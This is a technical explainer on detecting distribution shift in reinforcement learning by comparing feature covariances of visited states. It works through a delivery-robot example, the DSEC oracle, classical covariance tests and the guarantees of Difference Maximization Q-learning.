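# Detecting distribution shift in reinforcement learning from the feature covariance of visited states

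## How a new policy can invalidate an old value estimate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards to make a series of decisions. Many agents estimate the value of each situation, meaning how much reward to expect from it, using data from situations they have already met. When an agent changes its policy, or way of choosing, it ends up in other situations, where the old estimate may be badly wrong. Since 2019 researchers have built a family of tests that detect this problem by comparing the feature covariance, a summary of the visited situations, between the new data and the old. The tests signal a shift when the new policy leads to situations that the old data hardly cover.

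### A robot and two corridors

For example, a delivery robot might start at a junction, turn into the left or right corridor, drive to the end and collect any parcels it finds. The junction and the two corridors are its *states*, and the two turns are its *actions*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, as in "turn left 99 times out of 100". One run from the junction to the end of a corridor is an *episode*. Each parcel gives a reward of 1, and the *return* is the total reward from some point until the episode ends. In longer tasks, the return usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

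The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The *Q-function* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Suppose the left corridor holds two parcels on average and the right corridor three. The corridors then have values 2 and 3 under any policy, because the robot has no choices once it is inside. The junction's value depends on the policy. It is 2.01 for a robot that turns left 99% of the time and 2.9 for one that turns left 10% of the time. An agent that had the Q-function of the best possible policy could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest Q-value, but real agents have to estimate these values from the episodes they have seen.

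### Two ways for the visited states to change

Suppose the robot has turned left in 99 of its first 100 episodes, and an exploration rule then makes it turn right 90 times out of 100. The building hasn't changed, but the robot now spends most of its time in a different part of it. Its *visitation distribution*, the distribution of states (or state-action pairs) that a policy reaches when the agent runs it, has changed. In their definitions, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, discount later steps, while Du, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning with Function Approximation via Distribution Shift Error Checking Oracle*, keep a separate distribution for every step of the episode. For the robot, we only need to consider the step after the junction, where the old policy gives left and right probabilities of 0.99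 and 0.01, and the new policy gives them 0.10 and 0.90.

The probability of a whole episode, which Murphy writes as a product, makes it plain why a new policy is enough to do this:

p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p_S(s₁|s₀, a₀) · p_R(r₀|s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

The environment determines the starting distribution p₀, the transition probabilities p_S and the reward distribution p_R. The agent controls only its policy π, but it uses π to choose every action, so changing π alone makes some episodes more common and others rarer.

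An environment-caused shift works through the other factors. For example, parcels stop arriving on the left, or a blocked door sends the robot back to the junction. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "distributional shift" for changes in the mechanisms that generate the data. They include changes in how hardware or numerical precision turns a policy into actions, but exclude ordinary policy updates, and they treat the gap between an old dataset and a newly learned policy as a consequence of learning. Chi and colleagues call that gap "distribution shift", as do most of the papers that propose covariance tests. The labels "policy-caused" and "environment-caused" avoid this disagreement and separate cases that need different remedies. After a policy-caused shift, the old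 data is still true but too little of it is relevant to the new policy, whereas after an environment-caused shift some of it may be false.

To judge the new policy π′ at all, the agent needs accurate values of the old policy π in the new states that π′ visits. This follows from the *performance difference lemma*, which *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) takes from Kakade and Langford (2002). By this lemma, the gain from switching from π to π′ equals the average of Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) over the state-action pairs that π′ visits, up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted case.

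One possible correction is to reweight the old data by the ratio of new to old visitation probabilities. Three standard methods for updating a policy (conservative policy iteration, trust region policy optimization and proximal policy optimization) replace this ratio with 1 because it generally cannot be computed, as *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) explains. If each state has only one possible history, the ratio can be computed from the action probabilities along the way, but its variance still grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Comparing feature covariances takes far less computation.

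### What the old data determine

A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it cannot keep a separate value for every state. Instead, it describes each state s by a *feature vector* φ(s), a list of d numbers that an engineer or a pretrained neural network supplies. A linear value estimate is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s)ᵀθ, and learning means finding the weights θ. The example needs only two features, with φ = (1, 0) in the left corridor and φ = (0, 1) in the right. The true weights are θ* = (2, 3). The existence of such weights is an important assumption, called *realizability*.

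*Ridge regression* is the usual way to fit the weights. It minimises the squared prediction errors on the observed returns y₁, …, yₙ plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which keeps the weights from growing large without evidence. The solution is

θ̂ = (nΣ + λI)⁻¹ (y₁φ₁ + … + yₙφₙ), where Σ = (φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ)/n.

The diagonal of the *feature covariance* matrix Σ holds the average square of each feature, and the other entries hold the average products of pairs of features. For the robot's first 100 episodes, Σ is diagonal, with entries 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose the 99 left trips found two parcels on average and the single right trip also found two. With λ = 1, the matrix nΣ + λI has diagonal entries 100 and 2, and the estimate is θ̂ = (198/100, 2/2) = (1.98, 1). The estimate for the left corridor is almost exact. The estimate for the right corridor is two parcels too low, partly through bad luck and partly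 because the penalty pulls a weight towards zero when only one observation supports it.

This error hardly shows under the old policy. The usual measure of a value estimate weights the squared error in each state by how often the policy visits it, and which states are visited often depends strongly on the policy (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). If e = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the weights and Σ is a policy's feature covariance, the mean squared error over that policy's states is eᵀΣe. For the same estimate, this is 0.04 under the old policy and 3.6 under the new one, 89 times as much. If the robot used its estimate to judge the new policy, it would predict a loss of 0.87 parcels per episode, when the true result is a gain of 0.89.

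How large can the error be in each direction? A bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, gives an answer. Write G for nΣ + λI. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every feature vector φ at once,

|φᵀθ̂ − φᵀθ*| ≤ √(φᵀG⁻¹φ) · (R√(2 log(√(det G / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·S).

Here R measures the noise in the returns and S is an upper limit on the length of θ*. The bracket is the same for all states, so the bound differs between states only through √(φᵀG⁻¹φ), which is 0.1 for the left corridor and 0.71 for the right. If a corridor's parcel count never differs from its average by more than one, R can be 1. With S = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 7.4. The error bound is then 0.74 parcels for the left value and 5.2 parcels for the right, which is too loose to be of much use. The proof allows the learner to choose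 its next state based on earlier results, as an agent always does. Simpler regression results often don't hold in that case.

The same bound can be drawn as an ellipse of plausible weights, with the left weight on the horizontal axis and the right weight on the vertical. The ellipse is centred at θ̂ = (1.98, 1) and extends 0.74 to either side and 5.2 up and down. The true weights (2, 3) lie inside it, almost directly above the centre. More left trips would narrow the ellipse but barely change its height. If the robot had never turned right, only the penalty and the assumed S would have kept the height finite.

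A poorly covered direction can be a combination of features rather than a single feature. If both features equal 1 in every old state, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the ellipse is tilted. Suppose a new policy reaches states with features (1, −1), whose values depend only on that difference. The average square of each feature stays the same, but the average product of the two features changes from 1 to −1, so we need to compare whole matrices to detect the shift.

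A common textbook version of the ellipse takes its size from the chi-squared distribution, which is correct for Gaussian noise. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) warns that this version can fail as a finite-sample guarantee when the assumptions of the regression model do not hold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Gaussian noise, but they require the true values to be linear in the features.

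Some detectors use a *centred* covariance, which subtracts the mean feature vector before taking products and so measures spread around the mean. A robot that turned left in every episode would have a centred covariance of zero, even though its data would determine the left value very well. In this report, "feature covariance" without a qualifier means the uncentred matrix, because that is the one in the regression above.

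### The parts of a detector

Every detector in this family needs *reference data*, the states on which the current estimate was fitted, and new data, the states that the changed policy visits. The detector summarizes the comparison between them in a single number, the *statistic*, and raises an alarm if it crosses a *threshold*. The *action* that follows may be to collect returns under the new policy and refit the estimate, go back to the old policy, or stop. The comparison doesn't require new returns. Du and colleagues point out that their test, the distribution shift error checking (DSEC) oracle, uses states but not reward values, so it can run before anyone has measured how accurate the estimate is on the new states.

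Three kinds of statistic recur in the literature.

- The *covariance ratio* is the largest factor, over all directions in feature space, by which the new policy's feature covariance exceeds that of the reference data. For the robot it is 0.90/0.01 = 90, in the direction of the right corridor.
- The *determinant* of G shrinks the whole matrix to one number, which grows as the error ellipse loses area; one more left trip would multiply it by 1.01 and one more right trip by 1.5.
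- The *elliptical score* φ(s)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s) rates a single state (about 1 on the left, 100 on the right), and the *Mahalanobis distance*, which detectors for deep agents use, does the same with distances from the reference mean and the centred covariance.

The covariance ratio has the most direct link to error. The mean squared error is eᵀΣe, so if the true values are linear in the features, moving to the new policy can multiply the error by at most the covariance ratio. The robot's error grew by a factor of 89, just under the limit of 90. If the old error is 0.04 and an error of 0.4 is acceptable, any ratio up to 10 is safe, which suggests using 10 as a threshold.

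Chi and colleagues compare an optimal policy with a fixed dataset using a more familiar measure of coverage, the largest ratio of visitation probabilities over all state-action pairs. The covariance ratio never exceeds the corresponding probability ratio and can be much smaller. For example, two sets of camera images with no image in common have an infinite probability ratio but may have nearly the same feature covariance.

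### False alarms and misses

A detector can correctly judge whether the visited states have changed and still be wrong about whether the value estimate is accurate, so false alarms and misses must be defined by the estimate's accuracy. Given a tolerance, such as a mean squared error of 0.4 over the new policy's states, a *false alarm* is an alarm when the estimate is still within the tolerance, and a *miss* is the absence of an alarm when it is not. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same distinction for prediction models in general. It defines a shift as harmful if it pushes the expected loss too far above its nominal level, and counts an alarm without such a shift as an error, however much the data have changed.

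Suppose the robot works in another building, where the right corridor holds one parcel on average instead of three, and has the same 100 episodes, including the single right trip that found two parcels. Its estimate for the right corridor is again 1, which is now correct. The visited states are identical in the two buildings, so the covariance ratio is 90 and the alarm sounds in both. The alarm is justified only in the three-parcel building, but no statistic of the visited states can distinguish the two cases.

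*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar point outside reinforcement learning, for pretrained models that make predictions from tables. The loss of accuracy depends only on how much probability moves onto the cases that the model gets wrong, which a statistic computed without labels cannot detect. The paper's detector raised false alarms on harmless shifts in bank marketing, credit default and hospital readmission data. Requiring a second test, based on the model's confidence, to fire as well reduced false alarms on some data. On harmless shifts in an Amazon dataset, the rate at which the detector correctly stayed silent rose from 0.91 to 0.99. On the bank marketing data it stayed at 0.23, because the model lost confidence there without losing accuracy. If the model were overconfident, the second test would suppress true alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024)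 takes a related approach, using estimated errors in place of the true ones and a calibrated threshold to limit false alarms.

Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that a shift in distribution need not hurt performance. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained agents on eight small problems in which they could compute the true Q-function. They measured how far the training distribution moved from one iteration to the next and found very little correlation with the agents' returns. A scheme that concentrates on state-action pairs with large errors caused the greatest shift and still performed well. This is a good argument against treating every shift as harmful. However, it gives little reason to ignore coverage, because the experiment computed every fitting target exactly and so removed the sampling error that makes poorly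 covered states dangerous.

A covariance test can also miss changes that make the value estimate wrong. If parcels stop arriving in the left corridor while the robot keeps its old policy, the visited states and their features stay the same, so the test has nothing to detect, although the estimate of 1.98 is now wrong by almost two parcels. Two changes in the environment can also mask each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side through a camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, so "left" still appears 70 per cent of the time. The test can also miss a shift caused by a new policy when the features are too coarse. Suppose the robot starts taking a lift to an upper corridor that has no parcels but has the same features as the left one, φ = (1, 0). The new states add nothing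 unusual to the covariance, and the robot expects two parcels on every trip.

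## A test for linear predictors: the distribution shift error checking oracle

The DSEC oracle is a good test for studying these errors closely because its definition is exact and, for linear value estimates, you can work out its answer by hand. In algorithm theory, an *oracle* is a subroutine that an algorithm can call without regard to how it works. Du and colleagues built theirs for Difference Maximization Q-learning, an algorithm that uses it to decide whether to explore further.

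### Two functions that agree on the old states

The oracle takes a set of old states, a set of new states, a class of candidate value functions and two tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂. It searches the class for two functions, f₁ and f₂, that almost agree on the old states but disagree as much as possible on the new ones:

v = max E_new[(f₁(s) − f₂(s))²], subject to E_old[(f₁(s) − f₂(s))²] + Λ(f₁, f₂) ≤ ε₁.

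Here E_old and E_new are averages over the old and new visitation distributions, and Λ is a *regulariser*, a small penalty that keeps the search bounded. The oracle raises an alarm if v is at least ε₂.

The oracle searches over two functions because the agent doesn't know the true value function and so can't compute its estimate's error directly. Let f₁ be the agent's fitted estimate and f₂ the true value function. By realizability, f₂ is in the function class, and regression theory bounds the average squared difference between f₁ and f₂ on the old states by some ε₁. This pair is therefore one of the candidates in the search, so the estimate's mean squared error on the new states is at most the maximum v. If v is below ε₂, the old estimate is accurate enough for the new policy.

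This argument also explains why the oracle needs no rewards from the new policy. The agent used rewards to fit f₁, and the quality of that fit determines ε₁. The search then only compares known candidate functions with each other, and the agent can compute their differences at any state without rewards. The agent still has to reach or simulate the new states.

The formula above is the *population form*, which assumes that the two visitation distributions are known. In practice, the agent only has samples, so Du and colleagues also define a *sample form* that replaces both expectations with averages over collected states. If there are no old states, the sample form always raises an alarm.

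### From two functions to one eigenvalue

For most function classes this search is hard. For linear functions it reduces to a standard calculation.

The linear predictors f₁(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ₁ and f₂(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ₂ differ at state s by φ(s)ᵀx, where x = θ₁ − θ₂, so we can search over the single vector x instead of two functions. As before, the mean squared difference over a set of states is xᵀΣx. Du and colleagues choose a regulariser of the form λ‖x‖². With M₁ = Σ_old + λI and M₂ = Σ_new, the problem is to maximise xᵀM₂x subject to xᵀM₁x ≤ ε₁.

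The constraint describes an ellipsoid of differences that the old data cannot rule out. A change of variables turns it into a ball. Let M₁^(1/2) be the symmetric, positive definite matrix whose square is M₁ (for a diagonal matrix, take the square root of each diagonal entry), and let

u = M₁^(1/2) x / √ε₁, so that x = √ε₁ M₁^(−1/2) u.

The constraint becomes ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and the quantity to maximise becomes

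uᵀ (ε₁ M₁^(−1/2) M₂ M₁^(−1/2)) u.

The largest value of such an expression over the unit ball is the top eigenvalue of the matrix in the bracket, so v equals this eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvector gives the direction in which the estimate is most at risk. The calculation needs only two d × d matrices, so the agent can discard the old states once it has added them to M₁.

Factoring ε₁ out of the bracket leaves the largest value of xᵀM₂x / xᵀM₁x over all directions x. Apart from the regulariser, this is the covariance ratio. The oracle therefore raises an alarm when the covariance ratio reaches ε₂/ε₁.

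Suppose the delivery robot used to turn left on 90% of its trips and right on 1%, and spent the other 9% at a charging point, where both features and the value are 0. Its new policy turns left half the time and right half the time. The old covariance is diag(0.9, 0.01), the new one is diag(0.5, 0.5), and we can ignore the regulariser for now. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.05, the matrix is

0.01 × diag(0.5/0.9, 0.5/0.01) = diag(0.0056, 0.5).

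Its top eigenvalue is 0.5, ten times the tolerance, so the test raises an alarm. The worst difference is x = (0, 1), the difference between two value functions that are one parcel apart in the right corridor. It contributes 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error on the old trips, just within ε₁, and 0.5 on the new trips.

If the policies are swapped, the robot used to split its trips evenly and now turns left 90% of the time. The matrix is 0.01 × diag(0.9/0.5, 0.01/0.5) = diag(0.018, 0.0002), and v is 0.018. The oracle raises no alarm because the old data cover the left corridor well, and going there more often can multiply the error by at most 1.8.

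### What the regulariser prevents

If the robot had never turned right under the old policy, the second diagonal entry of Σ_old would be 0. Without the regulariser, M₁ would then have no inverse, and a single right turn by the new policy would make v infinite. The old data can easily lack right turns by chance, because a robot that turns right on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of never doing so in 100 trips.

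With λ = 0.001, the constraint limits the difference in the unseen weight to √(ε₁/λ), or about 3.2 parcels. A new policy that turned right half the time would still trigger the alarm, with v = 5. One that turned right once in 1,000 trips would not, with v = 0.01. In the original example, v falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45.

The regulariser also limits the length of x, which the proof needs in order to connect the sample form to the population form. Sample covariances are slightly wrong, and the resulting error in xᵀΣx grows with ‖x‖². But if λ is too large, the constraint will exclude the agent's actual error and the guarantee will fail. In the proof by Du and colleagues, the true weights have length at most 1, while the weights fitted by ridge regression with penalty ε² (where ε is the overall target accuracy) are only guaranteed to have length at most 1/ε². They therefore set the oracle's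 λ to ε⁶, which keeps λ‖x‖² to at most roughly ε².

### The same ratio as an assumption

Other theorists assume a bound on the covariance ratio instead of measuring it. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) does this, and calls the ratio the "relative condition number". Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, assumes that a constant C bounds the ratio for every policy, and proves that a number of trajectories proportional to C is then enough to learn a good policy. This condition is weaker than a bound on the ratio of visitation probabilities, but the amount of data in Zheng's guarantee grows polynomially with B, the largest length that the true weights could have. Under the stronger condition, it grows only logarithmically with B. Whether the logarithmic rate is possible under the weaker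 condition, when the values are only approximately linear, is an open question.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) includes a lemma that there is always a data distribution that keeps the ratio at or below d, the number of features. For the robot, splitting the data evenly between the corridors keeps every policy's ratio at or below 2, which is why the swapped example was so harmless.

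### How the oracle differs from a test of equal covariance

A similar idea appeared earlier in work on classifiers and regression models that are trained on one dataset and applied to another. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, defined the *discrepancy distance* between two distributions as the largest change in the disagreement between any two functions in a class. For linear functions and squared error, it depends on the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σ_new − Σ_old. In the robot example this is 0.49, whichever policy came first.

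The discrepancy distance uses the difference between the two covariances, while the oracle uses their ratio, and this matters for rare states. If a feature's average square rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the difference is only 0.0099, but the error in that direction can grow by a factor of 100. The discrepancy distance also covers all pairs of functions with bounded weights, while the oracle covers only pairs that nearly agree on the old data. Mansour and colleagues used the discrepancy distance for a different purpose, reweighting the old examples to make it as small as possible.

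Statisticians have tested whether two covariance matrices are equal since long before this. The best-known method is Box's M test, from 1949, which Friendly and Sigal (2018), in *Visualizing Tests for Equality of Covariance Matrices*, describe as still the main procedure in statistical software. For samples of n₁ and n₂ states with centred covariances S₁ and S₂, the statistic is

M = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ln|S_p| − (n₁ − 1) ln|S₁| − (n₂ − 1) ln|S₂|,

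where S_p is the pooled covariance, a weighted average of S₁ and S₂, and |S| is the determinant. M is zero when the two matrices are equal and grows as they diverge. If the data are Gaussian and the true covariances are equal, M approximately follows a chi-squared distribution after a small correction.

Suppose the two matrices from the robot example came from 100 states each, with zero-mean Gaussian features, so that centring makes no difference. M is then about 262, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8. Swapping the policies gives the same value, because the formula is symmetric in the two samples. Box's M is therefore just as large when the robot narrows its behaviour to a corridor it has visited often as when it moves to one it has hardly visited.

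With enough data, the test also flags trivial differences. If the new policy raises the variance of one of two features by 5% and changes nothing else, 20,000 states from each policy give M ≈ 11.9, which again exceeds the threshold. The covariance ratio is 1.05, so the mean squared error can grow by at most 5%. More states would increase M further but would only bring the oracle's estimate of the ratio closer to 1.05.

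Roy's largest root test, another classical test, resembles the oracle more closely because it is also based on the most extreme direction. *On Gaussian Comparison Inequality and Its Application to Spectral Analysis* (2016) extends it to large numbers of features, but takes the absolute value of the difference in each direction, so a fall in variance counts as much as a rise. *The Tracy-Widom law for the Largest Eigenvalue of F Type Matrix* (2015) uses almost the same eigenvalue as the oracle, but its threshold is the value that the eigenvalue would rarely exceed by chance if the covariances were equal. With few features and thousands of states, this threshold is only slightly above 1, so the harmless ratio of 1.8 would easily exceed it. The oracle's threshold is set by the error that the agent can tolerate and doesn't depend on the amount of data.

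Friendly and Sigal warn that Box's M, one of the classical tests, is very sensitive to outliers and non-Gaussian data, and neural network features are often non-Gaussian. Box himself criticized preliminary tests on variances for being less robust than the analyses they are meant to protect. *Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections* (2020) points out that the test also fails when there are more features than samples, because the sample covariances are then singular. The oracle can still run in this case because it adds λI to the old covariance, but its answer then depends heavily on λ.

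Box's M and the oracle are both sensitive to directions with little variance. In a classic dataset of iris measurements, Friendly and Sigal found that two combinations of the four measurements accounted for 98% of the variance, yet the species differed more clearly in the other two. Engineers often discard such directions to save computation, but this would be a mistake with the oracle. The right corridor contributes only about 1% of the total in the robot's old covariance, but the oracle would not raise an alarm without it.

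*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticizes tests for distribution shift in general because they do not account for how much a shift affects the model's performance. Some detectors for classifiers address this much as the oracle does. In the Detectron framework, which *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) uses as a test case, a second model is trained to disagree with the deployed one on new, unlabelled data. The shift counts as harmful if the two models disagree significantly more often than they would on data from the original distribution.

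### Alarms without an error

If the assumptions hold, the estimate is accurate whenever the oracle raises no alarm. An alarm shows only that the old data allow a large error, because v is the same whether or not the estimate is wrong, as with the two buildings that had identical visits but different parcel counts.

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose there are 100 features and the new policy multiplies the average square by 50 in one direction, leaving the other 99 unchanged. If the old errors came only from random noise in an ordinary least-squares fit, each direction would contribute equally to the old error on average. An old error of 0.01 would then grow to about 0.015. The oracle returns 0.5, which is the new error if all of the old error was in the direction that changed.

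This pessimism is reasonable, however, because an agent that acts on its own estimates tends to choose the states it overrates, so the errors it meets under a new policy are not a random sample. A false alarm also does limited harm in the algorithm of Du and colleagues, where it leads to further exploration. It would do more harm in a system that responded by shutting down.

### Errors without an alarm

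If the oracle misses a harmful shift, one of its assumptions has failed. For example, the environment may have changed, or the error in the old estimate may have exceeded ε₁. The most difficult failures involve the features.

Suppose the robot in the earlier example used to turn left on 90% of its trips and now always takes the lift to the empty upper corridor, which has the same features as the left corridor. The oracle returns only v = 0.011, although the mean squared error is about 4. No sensible change to the thresholds can fix this, because every function in the class assigns the same value to both corridors, so any two functions that disagree about the upper corridor disagree equally about the left one.

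A third feature that marks the upper floor would solve the problem, because the old data would contain nothing in that direction and the alarm would sound. But every extra feature adds directions in which the worst case can occur, so features rich enough to prevent misses tend to produce more false alarms and require more data.

Two sets of states can also have the same covariance but different features. Suppose the only feature is +1 in half of the old states and −1 in the other half, and the new policy visits only the +1 states. The average squared feature is 1 in both cases, so the oracle detects no change. This is correct if the true value is a multiple of the feature, because an error in the weight then causes a prediction error of the same size in every state. If the true value also includes a constant, the linear class can't represent it, and the old estimate may be wrong in the +1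 states. Adding a second feature that always equals 1 lets the class represent the constant and raises the covariance ratio for this shift from 1 to 2.

Real value functions are rarely exactly linear in any fixed set of features. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues named this as a limitation. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a distribution shift can greatly magnify the errors caused by small departures from linearity. Their construction has two candidate functions, neither exactly right. For instance, one might be wrong by 0.05 everywhere, and the other exact in 98% of the old cases but wrong by 0.35 in the remaining 2%. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.0025 on the old data, so least squares may choose the second, even with unlimited data. If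 the new cases all come from the bad 2%, the second function's mean squared error rises to about 0.12, which is 50 times as large.

This matters for the choice of ε₁. Under realizability, the error on the old states shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so it makes sense to lower ε₁ as well. Without realizability, part of the error never goes away. If ε₁ kept falling, the oracle would eventually stop reporting shift even though the magnified error remained. Amortila and colleagues instead change the regression so that it compares two candidate functions only on the cases where they clearly disagree. In the limit of unlimited data, the error of their method does not depend on the size of the shift. Zheng accepts some magnification and bounds it. If linear functions can represent every policy's values to within η, the guarantee on the learned policy worsens by at most 54H√(Cd)·η, where H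 is the number of steps in an episode.

### Choosing the thresholds

The alarm depends only on whether the covariance ratio reaches ε₂/ε₁, so raising ε₂ or lowering ε₁ makes it less likely to go off. In the first robot example, raising ε₂ to 0.6 would remove the alarm, but the agent would then have to accept a mean squared error of up to 0.6. Lowering ε₁ to 0.0005 would also remove it, with v = 0.025. That setting is valid only if the old trips have determined the right corridor's value to within about 0.22 parcels, which would take roughly 20 times as many trips as an ε₁ of 0.01.

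The threshold ε₂/ε₁ should be at least d, the number of features. Even when the data are split evenly between the corridors, a robot that always turns left has a covariance ratio of 2, so a threshold below 2 could cause alarms that more data would not prevent. Du and colleagues require a threshold of at least d in their proof that the number of alarms is limited.

Du and colleagues derive ε₂ from how accurate the value estimates must be for the agent to choose a best action. Let γ be the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one in any state. If every estimate is within γ/2 of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is a best action. A mean squared error of γ²ε/(4H) ensures that an estimate is off by more than γ/2 in at most a fraction ε/H of the visited states, and they set ε₂ slightly lower, at γ²ε/(5H). But γ depends on the optimal value function, which the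 agent is still trying to learn. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked how anyone could compute γ in practice, and still considered this a problem after reading the reply.

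## Difference Maximization Q-learning: using the test to decide when to stop exploring

In Du and colleagues' Difference Maximization Q-learning (DMQ), each alarm from the DSEC oracle identifies a policy worth exploring with, and the agent stops exploring when the alarms stop. The agent tries to learn Q*, the Q-function of the best policy, in tasks with H steps, K actions and a total reward between 0 and 1. It fits a separate linear function of the state's features for each step and action.

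### The three routines

For each step h, DMQ keeps a set of exploration policies, which starts with a single policy that acts at random. For each policy in the set, DMQ also keeps N states that the policy reached at step h. The oracle uses these states as its reference data.

- The *main loop* fits the last step first and works back to step 1. It then returns the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value.
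- The *fitting routine* deals with one step h. For each action a, it calls the checking routine and then collects episodes in which the agent follows a stored policy up to step h, takes action a, and acts greedily until the end. It fits the estimate for a to the states at step h and the total reward that followed each of them. After the last action, it collects fresh reference states for step h.
- The *checking routine* collects N episodes of the same kind for each stored policy. It compares the states that they reach at every later step with the reference data for that step, starting at step H and working back to step h + 1. If the oracle raises an alarm, the routine adds the combined policy (stored policy, then a, then greedy) to the set for the later step and calls the fitting routine to refit that step.

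DMQ works backwards because the rewards it records at step h depend on the greedy choices at all later steps. Refitting a step can change the greedy choice there and therefore the states that follow, which the checking routine may already have tested. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, describe a version of DMQ that restarts the checks after every alarm. The last round of checks is then free of alarms and applies to the estimates the agent will use.

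Suppose the delivery robot now faces a row of ten junctions. If it turns right at all ten, it reaches a storeroom worth 1. A left turn at any junction takes it to a corridor worth 0.5. The features record only whether the robot is still on the route to the storeroom. A robot that turns at random reaches the storeroom on average once in 1,024 trips, and DMQ has to start with random trips like these.

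Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that, in this example, the alarm sounds when a new policy's probability of reaching the storeroom is more than eight times the sum of the stored policies' probabilities. DMQ fits the last step, then the tenth junction, the ninth and the eighth. A robot that turns at random until it reaches the tenth, ninth or eighth junction and then keeps right gets to the storeroom two, four or eight times as often as one that always turns at random, so there is no alarm. At the seventh junction the factor is 16, the alarm sounds, and DMQ stores the new policy. It stores another at the third junction. After that, even a robot that always turns right causes no alarm at the last step, because its probability of 1 is only 3.75 times the sum for the three stored policies.

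### Why no alarm means a small error

Consider a later step with n stored policies, whose feature covariances are Σ₁, …, Σₙ. Let e be the error in the estimated weights for one action, and let

A = λI + Σ₁ + … + Σₙ.

The regression analysis guarantees that eᵀAe ≤ ε_s, for a tolerance ε_s that Du and colleagues work out in advance. The reference data mix the n policies equally, so the oracle uses A/n in place of A and sets ε₁ = ε_s/n, which gives the same constraint. As before, if the oracle raises no alarm, the mean squared error on the new states is below ε₂ = γ²ε/(5H), where γ is the smallest action gap.

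Sampling error raises this limit to γ²ε/(4H), but the greedy action is still wrong in at most a fraction ε/H of the states at each step. Over H steps, the agent therefore makes no mistakes in at least a fraction 1 − ε of its episodes. The loss in any episode is at most 1, so the expected loss is at most ε.

For this to work, the regression has to be accurate, and it helps that DMQ fits its estimates to observed returns. The return after taking action a in state s equals Q*(s, a) plus random noise, minus the reward the agent loses through later mistakes. An error in a later value estimate affects this return only if it changes the agent's choice. If the gap is 0.2 and a later estimate is 0.09 too high, the agent still chooses correctly and the error doesn't affect the return. With bootstrapping, the whole 0.09 could enter the regression target.

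This also explains why the errors don't grow as DMQ works backwards. At the later steps, the permitted mean squared error is proportional to ε and reduces the agent's expected reward by at most ε. The bias that this reduction adds to the recorded returns has a mean square of at most Cε², where C is a constant from one of the theorem's assumptions. The new estimate then has a mean squared error of at most 4(C + 2)ε², averaged over the stored policies, and at most n times that for any one of them. When ε is small enough, the bound for a single policy is again below γ²ε/(4H), so every step satisfies the same limit.

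### Why the alarms must end

DMQ is useful only if new policies eventually stop triggering the test. Du and colleagues show that they do by tracking the determinant of A, which measures how much of the feature space the stored policies cover.

Let M be the feature covariance of a policy that has just caused an alarm. When DMQ stores this policy, A becomes A + M, and

det(A + M) = det A · (1 + μ₁)(1 + μ₂)…(1 + μ_d),

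where μ₁, …, μ_d are the eigenvalues of A^(−1/2) M A^(−1/2). None of them is negative. Because of the alarm, there is a direction x with xᵀMx ≥ ε₂ and xᵀAx ≤ ε_s, so the largest eigenvalue is at least ε₂/ε_s. Du and colleagues choose the tolerances so that this ratio is at least d. The determinant therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + d, which is never less than 2.

The determinant can't keep doubling for long. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so each stored policy adds at most 1 to any eigenvalue of A. With n policies, no eigenvalue exceeds n + 1, and the determinant is at most (n + 1)^d. It starts at λ^d and at least doubles with every policy after the first, so

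2^(n−1) λ^d ≤ (n + 1)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in n and the right side only polynomially. For d = 10 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the inequality holds only up to n = 281. Du and colleagues give a simpler but slightly looser limit of 2d log(d/λ), which is about 322 here. They also use a looser inequality that yields a factor of 2 rather than 1 + d, which is 11 here and would lower the limit to 76.

The limit doesn't depend on the number of states and depends only weakly on λ, so even a tiny regulariser allows few extra alarms. If B is the limit for one step, the version by Wang and colleagues uses at most H(1 + B)²N episodes in total. With ten steps and B = 322, this comes to about a million times N.

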